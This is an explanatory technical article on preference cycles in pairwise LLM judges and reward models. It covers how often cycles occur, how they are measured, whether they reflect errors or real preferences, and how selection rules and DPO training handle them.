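# Intransitive judgments in pairwise reward models and the rules that choose among candidate responses

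## What are pairwise judges, candidate selection and preference cycles?

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses to it and decides which response is better. Developers often use a model for this because human raters are slow and expensive. They use the verdicts mainly to pick the best of several answers to show a user, and to supply examples or rewards for preference training, the stage that shapes a model's answers after it has learned to write text.

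A judge can prefer response A to response B, B to a third response C, and C to A. Such preferences are intransitive, and every ranking of the three responses contradicts at least one of them. Choosing a single winner, or a best and a worst response, then requires a rule. Voting theorists have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, and different rules can produce different winners from the same comparisons.

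### One response at a time, or two together

A scalar reward model gives each response one number on its own. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built one in the usual way. They took a language model of 8 billion parameters, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on pairs of responses so that the better response of each pair would get the higher number. The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into preferences:

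$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when $y_1$ leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two.

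A pairwise judge computes a separate verdict for each pair of responses, so it can prefer A to B and B to C but still prefer C to A. This cycle is impossible if each response has a single numerical score $r$ and the higher score wins, because $r(A) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(C)$ imply $r(A) > r(C)$.

The three pairs among responses A, B and C allow eight combinations of verdicts, of which six match a ranking and two are cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the direction of every majority preference in a set if and only if the set contains no cycle. The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter because it also constrains the strength of the preferences. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the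 time.

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, trained an early pairwise judge for language-model responses, which later work calls PairRM. It takes the prompt and both responses as a single input, so the network can relate words in one response directly to words in the other. They chose this design because responses from good models often differ only slightly, and even people struggle to rate such responses without seeing them side by side. Dong and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of the idea by training two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, one as a scalar model and the other to read both responses and answer with the letter A or B. On RewardBench, a set of test pairs with known better answers, the pairwise version was right on 94.7% of the reasoning pairs, against 86.4% for the scalar version. On chat and safety, the two were within about two points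 of each other.

Many newer judges write out an argument before giving a verdict. In *RM-OPD* (2026), the judge is given a question and two chatbots' answers, and must briefly compare them on the criteria that matter most for that question before choosing A or B. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also takes exactly two responses and may not declare a tie. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and also ranks the responses against each other. Unlike a scalar reward model, this judge scores each response with both in view, so the same response can get a 4 when paired with one response and a 3 when paired with another.

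When a judge reads two responses together, its verdict may depend on their order. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training, and NVIDIA's developers had the judge assess each response twice, in different positions. Comparing every pair of $n$ responses also takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, while scoring them separately takes only $n$ scores. Scalar models therefore remain useful, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial stage, uses one.

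Some designs allow cycles while processing each response only once, instead of processing every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the two-dimensional case, each vector is like a hand on a clock, and a response beats any other whose hand is less than half a turn ahead of its own. Responses with hands at twelve, four and eight o'clock therefore form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine these vectors with an ordinary score, so that one very good response can beat every member of a cycle.

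### Where developers use the comparisons

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to the same prompt, called the candidate set, and a judge selects the one to keep. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a test with 32 candidates per question, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The judge compared random pairs in a knockout tournament, with the winners advancing to the next round, for 31 comparisons in all. The larger of the two judges tested picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time on average, against 55.8% for a scalar reward model choosing from the same candidates. The judge and the scalar model also differ in their training data and in whether they reason before deciding, so we can't attribute the whole gap to pairwise comparison.

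Candidate sets also provide training data in the form of chosen/rejected pairs, which are two responses to one prompt, labelled better and worse. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two common ways to make these pairs. Both use the best candidate as the chosen response, but one draws the rejected response at random from the remaining candidates, while the other uses the worst. The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that selection is based on a hidden score, so there is always a best and a worst candidate, which may not be true with a pairwise judge.

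Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

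The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains $|\mathcal{D}|$ pairs, and the loss is an average over them. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The second formula defines $s_\theta(x,y)$, a score for each response. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before preference training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability, relative to the reference policy, compared with the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have the largest effect on training updates.

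DPO's formula is the Bradley-Terry model with each response's score expressed in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues asked which policy would earn the highest average score while staying near the reference policy. Under that policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, but the trained policy contains an implicit scalar one.

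Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, but a pairwise judge compares only two at a time. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With a pairwise judge, these rewards have to come from comparisons, and developers disagree about which comparisons to run. *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges 16 responses in a circle, compares each with the next, and averages the scores from each response's two matches. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, while judging all pairs would take 120. The later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares every response with one fixed response from another model, Gemma 4. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a scheme that runs three knockout tournaments on each group of eight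 responses, reshuffling them each time, for a total of 21 comparisons.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) treats picking one response out of eight by knockout as a low-compute substitute for a full reinforcement-learning run, on the grounds that repeated pairwise selection is the core operation in both. Best-of-n and preference training share the step relevant here, which is turning a set of comparisons into a winner or a set of rewards.

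### Comparison graphs, cycles and Condorcet winners

A comparison graph shows each response in a candidate set as a point, with an arrow from the preferred response to the less preferred one in each pair. When every pair has an arrow, the graph is a tournament, like a league in which each team plays every other team once and no game is drawn. *ELSPR* (2025) builds a tournament from a judge's verdicts on each question. A cycle is a closed loop of arrows. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which leaves out the arrow when the judge declares a tie, reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by recent models.

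A developer's choice of comparisons affects which cycles can appear. NVIDIA's circular schedule produces a ring of 16 arrows, which is a cycle only if all 16 point the same way round. Comparing every response with one fixed response produces a star, which has no loops. Both schedules leave out most of the pairs that could expose a cycle, but neither makes the judge more consistent.

For an example, suppose that a user asks why bread dough rises and a model writes three answers. A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the shortest. Suppose also that they rank as follows on the three criteria:

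| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria. It might prefer A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Each verdict is sensible by itself, and each criterion ranks the answers consistently, but together the verdicts form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that language models in general can make cyclic choices in a similar way, by combining several competing orderings that are each coherent. A judge can also produce a cycle by getting one of the three comparisons wrong.

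A Condorcet winner is a candidate that the judge prefers to every other candidate head-to-head. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described voting cycles in the eighteenth century. The bread example has no Condorcet winner, since each answer loses once. If the model wrote a fourth answer that beat all three, that answer would be a Condorcet winner, though the original three would still form a cycle. Best-of-n would then have an obvious choice, but a developer looking for the worst answer, to use as the rejected half of a training pair, would still have no clear choice among the original three.

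### Why a cycle forces a choice

Ranking the responses in a cycle means overruling one of the judge's verdicts. The order A, B, C overrules its preference for C over A, the order B, C, A overrules A over B, and the order C, A, B overrules B over C. Each order keeps the other two verdicts and puts a different response on top. If the judge was equally confident in all three comparisons, they give no reason to prefer one of these orders, so the selection procedure determines which response comes first, quite possibly without anyone having thought about that choice.

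One procedure in *LLM-Blender* shuffles the candidates, takes the first as the best so far, compares it with the next, keeps the winner, and continues to the end of the list. If A, B and C form a cycle, the shuffle determines which one is selected, because the last response in the list always beats the winner of the first comparison.

A preference cycle can also reverse the judge's preference in training pairs. Suppose that a developer ranks the responses A, B, C and pairs the best with the worst. A becomes the chosen response and C the rejected one, although the judge preferred C when it compared the two. The same happens with the other two orders, because the best and worst responses are always the pair on which the ranking differs from the judge's verdict. DPO then trains the policy to favour the response that the judge rejected.

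Developers of a scalar reward model still have to resolve this conflict, but they do so earlier, when they fit the model to data that may itself contain cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of scalar reward models, describes the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth, transitive approximation to a noisy and partly intransitive preference graph. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) treat the fitting itself as a voting rule, which developers select when they choose the training loss.

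## How often do judges produce cycles among candidate responses?

When recent judges compare four responses to one prompt, their verdicts contain a cycle in about 5–9% of cases. Other published figures range from below 1% to above 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count, especially how they treat ties and how many responses they compare at once.

### What the measures count

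The simplest measure is the share of triples, or groups of three responses, that form a cycle. The cycle rate is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one cycle. Suppose the bread example had a fourth answer, D, that beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle. Only one of the four triples, the one without D, is cyclic, so 25% of the triples are cyclic. For the cycle rate, the whole set counts as having a cycle.

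Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, measured the cycle rate for language-model judges. This was the first version of the paper now called *Voting with the Graph*, and the later version names the measure the Cycle Incidence Rate:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{candidate sets with at least one cycle}}{\text{all candidate sets}} \times 100\%$$

The judge compares every pair of responses in a set, and each preference becomes an arrow in a graph. An algorithm then searches for a group of two or more responses in which following the arrows can lead from any member to any other. Such a group exists exactly when the graph contains a cycle. Ties add no arrows, so a judge that declares more ties tends to produce cycles in fewer sets. Larger sets tend to contain cycles more often, because an extra response can create new cycles but can't remove old ones.

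Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use triples, but their main figures include more than cycles. They use the probability that the judge prefers one response to another, and treat anything from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. They also count a violation of transitivity when the judge prefers A to B and B to C but rates A and C as equal. These verdicts don't form a cycle, but no ranking fits them, even one that allows ties. Each pair has three possible outcomes, so a triple has 27 possible combinations of verdicts. Fourteen of them violate transitivity in this wider sense, and only two of those are cycles.

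*ELSPR* reports the share of responses that belong to a cyclic group. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changes with the order, the pair gets arrows in both directions. One such pair can place many responses in a cyclic group. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which it reads first. The arrows lead down the ranking from best to worst, and the two-way arrow leads back to the top, so all seven responses count as non-transitive. If the best and worst responses were instead treated as tied, with no arrow between them, there would be no cycle.

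The table shows which verdicts on three responses each study would count.

| Verdicts | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, with ties | *ELSPR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C | No | Yes | Yes |
| A beats B, B ties with C, A ties with C | No | Yes | Yes |
| A ties with B, both beat C | No | No | No |

All of these measures ignore how strong a preference is, apart from the allowance for ties. Xu and colleagues therefore add the Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation, which uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each comparison in a triple from the other two. Let $\phi_{AB}$ be the probability that the judge prefers A to B. The implied gap in score between them is

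$$s_{AB} = \ln\frac{\phi_{AB}}{1-\phi_{AB}}$$

Gaps add up under the Bradley-Terry model, so the gap between A and B should equal the gap between A and C minus the gap between B and C. The predicted probability is therefore $\hat\phi_{AB} = \sigma(s_{AC} - s_{BC})$. (The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed.) The deviation is the average distance between the observed and predicted probabilities:

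$$\text{SNTD} = \frac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{JSD}(\phi_{AB}\,\|\,\hat\phi_{AB}) + \text{JSD}(\phi_{BC}\,\|\,\hat\phi_{BC}) + \text{JSD}(\phi_{AC}\,\|\,\hat\phi_{AC})\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over repeated calls to the judge. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For two yes-or-no probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

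$$\text{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p)+H(q)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty and is highest at 50%. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and about 0.69 when they are as far apart as possible.

In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C with 73% probability each. The deviation is zero if A beats C with the required 88% probability. It is 0.10 at 51%, 0.11 at 49%, and 0.21 at 27%. The verdicts form a cycle once A's probability of beating C falls below 50%, but the deviation barely changes between 51% and 49%.

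A high deviation doesn't imply a cycle, though. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with 99% probability each is transitive, but its deviation is 0.13. Because A and B both beat C 99% of the time, the formula implies that A and B are evenly matched, but the judge prefers A to B 99% of the time.

### What chance alone would produce

A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would make 25% of triples cyclic, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles. It would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of four-candidate sets, because only 24 of the 64 equally likely outcomes of the six comparisons match a ranking.

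For a judge that is usually consistent, a better baseline is one with a settled order, which reverses each verdict independently with probability $e$. Suppose that the order is A, B, C. The judge produces a cycle if it reverses only the verdict on A and C, which has probability $e(1-e)^2$, or if it reverses the other two verdicts but not that one, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. These add up to

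$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

If each pairwise judgment independently has a 5% chance of being reversed, an average of 4.75% of triples are cyclic. Eight candidates contain 56 triples, so an average set would have about 2.7 cyclic ones.

Many reversals don't create a cycle, so a check for cycles misses them. If the order is A, B, C and the judge reverses only its verdict on the neighbours A and B, the result is the ranking B, A, C. With four candidates, three of the six pairs are neighbours, so a single reversal has an even chance of creating a cycle. With eight candidates, only seven of the 28 pairs are neighbours, and the chance rises to 75%.

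To get the cycle rate for any number of candidates, one can add up the chances of all the outcomes without a cycle. Each of these matches exactly one ranking of the candidates. If $N$ is the number of pairs, and a ranking $\rho$ disagrees with the settled order on $k(\rho)$ of them, then

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) = 1 - \sum_{\rho} e^{k(\rho)}(1-e)^{N-k(\rho)}$$

The results for three judges are as follows.

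| Chance of reversing each verdict | Cyclic triples | Sets of 4 with a cycle | Sets of 8 with a cycle | Sets of 16 with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 34% | 88% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 14% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 50% (coin toss) | 25% | 62.5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

As the number of candidates grows, the share of triples that are cyclic stays the same, but the cycle rate, meaning the share of sets with at least one cycle, rises steeply. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 8 to 12 candidates, where a judge that erred on 10% of comparisons produced a cycle in 94.7% of sets. A cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of candidates.

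### Rates for older and newer judges

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models that are now well out of date. They used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, and took responses from its public leaderboard. For each instruction, the judge compared the responses of three different models. It saw every pair in both orders, twice each, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four results. They repeated this for four groups of three models, chosen by the gaps between the models' leaderboard scores:

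| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps large | 0.25% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.25% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| Both gaps small | 2.9% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |

The paper's headline figures, 4.0–8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, include violations with ties. Actual cycles were much rarer, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, didn't clearly produce more of them. It often favoured a response because of its position, so averaging over the two orders left many of its preferences close to 50%. Most of its violations therefore involve ties. Its soft deviation was about twice that of GPT-4-Turbo, at 0.26–0.27 against 0.11–0.14. As the formula is written, this measure averages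 over individual calls, so position bias can raise it even when the averaged verdicts are transitive.

GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models were closely matched. Across 805 instructions, it produced 2 cycles when both gaps were large and 23 when both were small. Each count comes from only one group of three models, but Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-4-Turbo on every possible group of three from 20 models and found that violations were most common when the three had similar scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern in the four groups.

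Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they compared overall win rates, which average over instructions. One cycle did appear when they used a single call per comparison, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. The averages are reassuring for someone building a leaderboard, but they don't help a developer who is selecting among responses to one prompt, because there are no other instructions to average over.

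Liu and colleagues tested newer judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies one preferred response and three rejected ones for each prompt. They left out its section on ties. In the later version of the paper, the cycle rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The first version gives an average of 4.9% and a maximum of 6.7%. Both versions use the same benchmark and definition of a cycle, but the later one replaced GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A new model version can have a large effect, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of all the judges in the first version and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a rate of 8.2%.

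These rates look higher than the 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo, but they are for sets of four responses, not three. If there are no ties, a set of four with a cycle contains one or two cyclic triples out of four. A cycle rate of 5.0% therefore corresponds to between 1.3% and 2.5% of triples, and 8.2% to between 2.1% and 4.1%. The judges in both studies produce cycles in at most a few percent of triples, far below the 25% expected from coin tosses.

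A low cycle rate doesn't make a judge accurate, because a judge can be consistently wrong. With one prompt that Liu and colleagues tried, the judge Qwen3-32B identified the preferred response in 85.7% of comparisons and had a cycle rate of 6.7%. If the other 14.3% were independent reversals of a correct order, about a third of the sets of responses would contain a cycle. Most of the failures must therefore be consistent with some ranking of the responses, or be ties, which count as failures in the accuracy figure.

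### Judges trained for the task

The judges above are general-purpose models that researchers prompted to compare responses. *ELSPR* also tests judges trained specifically for comparison. It has them compare seven models' responses to AlpacaEval instructions. By its broad measure, 57% of responses belonged to a cyclic group when the judge was Auto-J, a trained judge with 13 billion parameters, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, a much larger general-purpose model. These percentages are not comparable with the cycle rates above because they count responses and include two-way arrows.

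The same study trained small judges on verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82% before training and 64% after training on all the verdicts, close to the larger model's score. The researchers then removed the roughly 20% of training examples that conflicted with a ranking of responses by total wins. Judges trained on the remaining examples scored 51% on average. Removing a random 20% gave results similar to using all the data, so the improvement came from which examples they removed. Agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

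A trained judge can therefore be more consistent than the model it learned from without being much better at predicting human choices. None of these studies tested PairRM, the small pairwise judge from *LLM-Blender*, so a developer can't tell from their figures what to expect from it.

### How the prompt and the form of the verdict change the rate

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B several prompts that differed in how readily they allowed a tie. The prompt that required absolute confidence to choose a winner had a cycle rate of 2.3%. Three others, which instructed the judge to prefer clear winners or to reserve ties for very similar responses, had rates of 5.7–6.7%. The absolute-confidence prompt also had the lowest accuracy, at 76.8%, compared with 82.0–85.7% for the others.

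Across the four prompts, accuracy and the cycle rate had a correlation of 0.98, which the first version of the paper describes as a dilemma between accuracy and consistency. But a tie counts as a failure in the accuracy figure and removes an arrow from the graph, so more ties can by themselves lower both numbers. Four prompts for one judge are also too few to show that more accurate judges are less consistent.

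In the other two studies, allowing ties made the results look worse. *ELSPR* reports that the share of responses in cyclic groups rose from 68% to 77% with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, and Xu and colleagues report that violations of transitivity increased for GPT-4-Turbo. Both studies count some combinations of wins and ties as intransitive even though they contain no cycle, so a developer who wants to know whether ties help needs to know how a study counts them.

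Asking the judge to reason before its verdict seems to increase cycles. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo on the three closely matched models. Across 805 instructions, it produced 23 cycles when it gave its verdict directly and 47 when it had to write out its reasoning first. With patterns that include ties also counted, the number rose from 68 to 153. Reasoning did, however, make the verdicts less dependent on the order of the responses. Giving the judge a checklist of questions, without written reasoning, left the number of cycles at 23.

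One possible explanation is that reasoning makes each verdict more extreme. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at the probabilities that judges assign to each possible verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Suppose a judge without reasoning prefers A with 90% probability in one order and 30% in the other. The average is 60%, a clear preference for A. If reasoning turns these into 100% and 0%, the average is 50%, and the direction of any remaining preference is close to arbitrary. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their result comes from one old judge and one group of models. Their result is still a reason for caution about the 5–9% range, because Liu and colleagues' prompts asked for a verdict without written reasoning.

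The way that a developer extracts a preference from the judge's output can also create cycles, even if the judge scores each response separately. Wang and colleagues had judges give each response a score from 1 to 9, and kept the probability of every score instead of only the likeliest one. One of their methods then prefers the response that is more likely to get the higher score if one draws a score for each at random. They point out that this method can be intransitive. Suppose that the judge gives each response three scores with equal probability:

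| Response | Possible scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A's score is higher than B's in five of the nine possible pairs of scores. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, which completes a cycle. Comparing average scores avoids the cycle because each response then has a single number, though here all three would tie.

### Different models or samples from one policy

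Developers who use a judge for best-of-n or training usually compare several samples from one model. Xu and colleagues and *ELSPR* instead compared outputs from different models, and Liu and colleagues' cycle rates come from a benchmark's fixed sets of one preferred and three rejected responses. None of these figures directly measures how often cycles occur among samples from a policy in training.

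There are two reasons to expect more cycles in training groups. Samples from one model probably resemble each other more than the outputs of different models do, and GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models it compared were closely matched. Training groups are also often larger than four, and the systems described earlier use groups of 8 or 16. If a judge's reversals are independent, a cycle rate of 5.0% among four candidates implies a reversal rate of about 1.7%, which would produce a cycle in about 30% of eight-candidate sets. A four-candidate cycle rate of 8.2% would imply cycles in about 45%. These projections are rough because real reversals are unlikely to be independent. Ties would also lower the numbers, and a judge may declare more of them when samples are similar.

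Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 user queries, and for each query the judge compared every pair of responses sampled from the model in training. The paper reports cycle rates only for the benchmark, but a developer with a similar setup could count the cycles among each query's responses without running more comparisons.

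## Are the cycles judge errors or real preferences?

Most of the evidence fits the view that cycles come from errors on close comparisons, but it doesn't rule out real cyclic preferences. If a cycle comes from a mistaken verdict, the judge has an underlying ranking, which a developer can try to recover by finding the mistake. But if the judge reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no ranking to recover, and overruling a verdict discards information.

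### How random errors would produce cycles

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues treat cycles as signs of random error. Their noise model resembles the judge described earlier, which has a settled order but randomly reverses some verdicts. The $n$ responses to a prompt have a true ranking, from $r_1$ (best) to $r_n$ (worst), and each verdict independently matches that ranking with probability $p$ above 50%. Every cycle must therefore contain a wrong arrow, because correct arrows only lead down the ranking.

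Some wrong arrows create many cycles and others create few. Suppose there are eight responses and the judge wrongly prefers the worst, $r_8$, to the best, $r_1$. The judge will probably still prefer $r_1$ to $r_4$ and $r_4$ to $r_8$, and these two correct verdicts form a cycle with the wrong one. Any of the six responses between $r_1$ and $r_8$ can complete a cycle this way. A correct arrow from $r_1$ to $r_8$ is much less likely to be in a cycle. It forms one with $r_4$ only if the judge makes two mistakes, preferring $r_8$ to $r_4$ and $r_4$ to $r_1$.

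For two responses $d$ places apart in the ranking, the expected number of three-response cycles that include the arrow between them is

$$\text{wrong arrow: } (d-1)\,p^2 + (n-d-1)\,p(1-p)$$

$$\text{correct arrow: } (d-1)(1-p)^2 + (n-d-1)\,p(1-p)$$

The first term in each line counts cycles through the responses ranked between the two, and the second counts cycles through all the others. With eight responses and $p = 0.9$, the formulas give these averages:

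| Places apart | Cycles through a wrong arrow | Cycles through a correct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 4.86 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues keep only the largest terms in their formulas and conclude that a wrong arrow between responses far apart in the ranking lies on at least about $p/(1-p)$ times as many cycles as a correct one, or nine times as many when $p$ is 0.9. They also say that wrong arrows lie on more cycles at any distance, but the full formulas show no difference for responses next to each other in the ranking. Cycles therefore help find large mistakes, such as ranking the worst response above the best, but not small ones.

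The same paper tests the idea on its simulated judges, with values of $p$ from 0.70 to 0.90. An algorithm ordered the responses, mainly by wins minus losses, and flagged every arrow that went against this order. On average, 85.2% of the flagged arrows were wrong, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. The share of flagged arrows that were wrong rose from 76.3% with 8 responses to 91.6% with 12, because a larger graph has more verdicts to check each arrow against. These simulated judges have a true ranking by design, so their cycles can only come from errors. The result shows that cycles can locate errors in that case, but it doesn't show whether real judges' cycles also come only from errors.

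### What the assumption of independence leaves out

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the prompt, and that some comparisons are noisier than others. Preferences can also be truly intransitive, for example when one response is more accurate and another more creative. They warn that their method may then remove valid preferences.

Most errors probably occur in close comparisons, whereas the model treats them as equally likely for every pair. Xu and colleagues found that judges were generally more likely to keep the same preference when the presentation order was reversed if the models being compared differed more in quality. If most errors involve neighbours in the ranking, a single error usually just swaps two responses and creates no cycle. Cycles would then come mainly from groups of three or more responses that are all hard to tell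 apart.

A judge's mistakes can also be correlated across comparisons. If it overlooks a factual error in response A, it may overrate A in every comparison. This moves A up the ranking without necessarily creating a cycle.

### Position bias as a source of cycles

A judge that tends to favour the first response it reads can produce a cycle without having a cyclic preference. Suppose it always picks the first response, and the prompts show A before B, B before C, and C before A. Its three verdicts then form a cycle. If the developer runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results, all three pairs become ties.

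Averaging also works for a milder bias, provided that it is the same for every pair. Let $s$ be the judge's underlying preference for A over B, measured as a gap in score, and let $b$ be the advantage of going first. The averaged probability of preferring A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(s+b) + \sigma(s-b)\big]$$

This is above 50% exactly when $s$ is positive, whatever the size of $b$. A constant bias therefore can't reverse an averaged verdict, so any remaining cycles must have another cause, such as a bias that varies between pairs.

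Xu and colleagues compared this averaging with showing each pair in one random order. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity by 17–44%, depending on which group of models it was judging, with the smallest reduction for the three closely matched models. Averaging slightly increased violations for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The order changed its preference on at least one pair for more than 96% of instructions, which explains the many near-ties described earlier.

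Some violations that involve ties are compatible with giving each response a single score. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with 52% probability, B to C with 52%, and A to C with 54%. The Bradley-Terry model fits these numbers almost exactly. But the study treats 52% as a tie and 54% as a win, so it records a violation. Strict cycles are better evidence of whether a judge has cyclic preferences.

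The next table splits the instructions by whether GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preference in both orders for all three pairs. It covers the three closely matched models and counts only strict cycles.

| Prompt | Cycles when all three preferences were stable | Cycles in the other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 1 of 217 | 22 of 588 |
| Direct verdict with a checklist | 0 of 227 | 23 of 578 |
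| Written reasoning first | 1 of 301 | 46 of 504 |
| Written reasoning and a checklist | 5 of 268 | 47 of 537 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to intransitivity but isn't its only cause. They suggest that the judge also has hidden criteria, which produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern when responses are similar in quality. The table only partly supports the first conclusion, because close comparisons are more prone to every kind of error. A verdict that changes with the order may only mean that the comparison was hard, and the cycle might have appeared without any position bias.

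Cycles whose preferences stay the same when the responses swap order are the most likely to be real, but there are at most five per prompt. Even these could come from other errors, such as a judge overlooking the same mistake in both orders. If hidden criteria were the main cause of cycles, one might expect an explicit checklist to remove some, but it didn't. However, a model wrote the checklists, and Xu and colleagues think they may have been too coarse to capture subtle differences.

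### Removing conflicting verdicts from a judge's training data

If conflicting verdicts are mostly errors, training a judge without them should make it more consistent and no less accurate. *ELSPR* provides a rough test of this. It ranked the responses in each cyclic group by wins, then trained small judges with and without the verdicts that contradicted the ranking.

The procedure counted responses with equal numbers of wins as tied. In a simple three-way cycle, each response has the same number of wins, so the procedure drops all the verdicts among them. It doesn't identify which verdict was wrong, and it would treat a real cyclic preference the same way. It also drops verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, so part of its effect may come from removing position bias.

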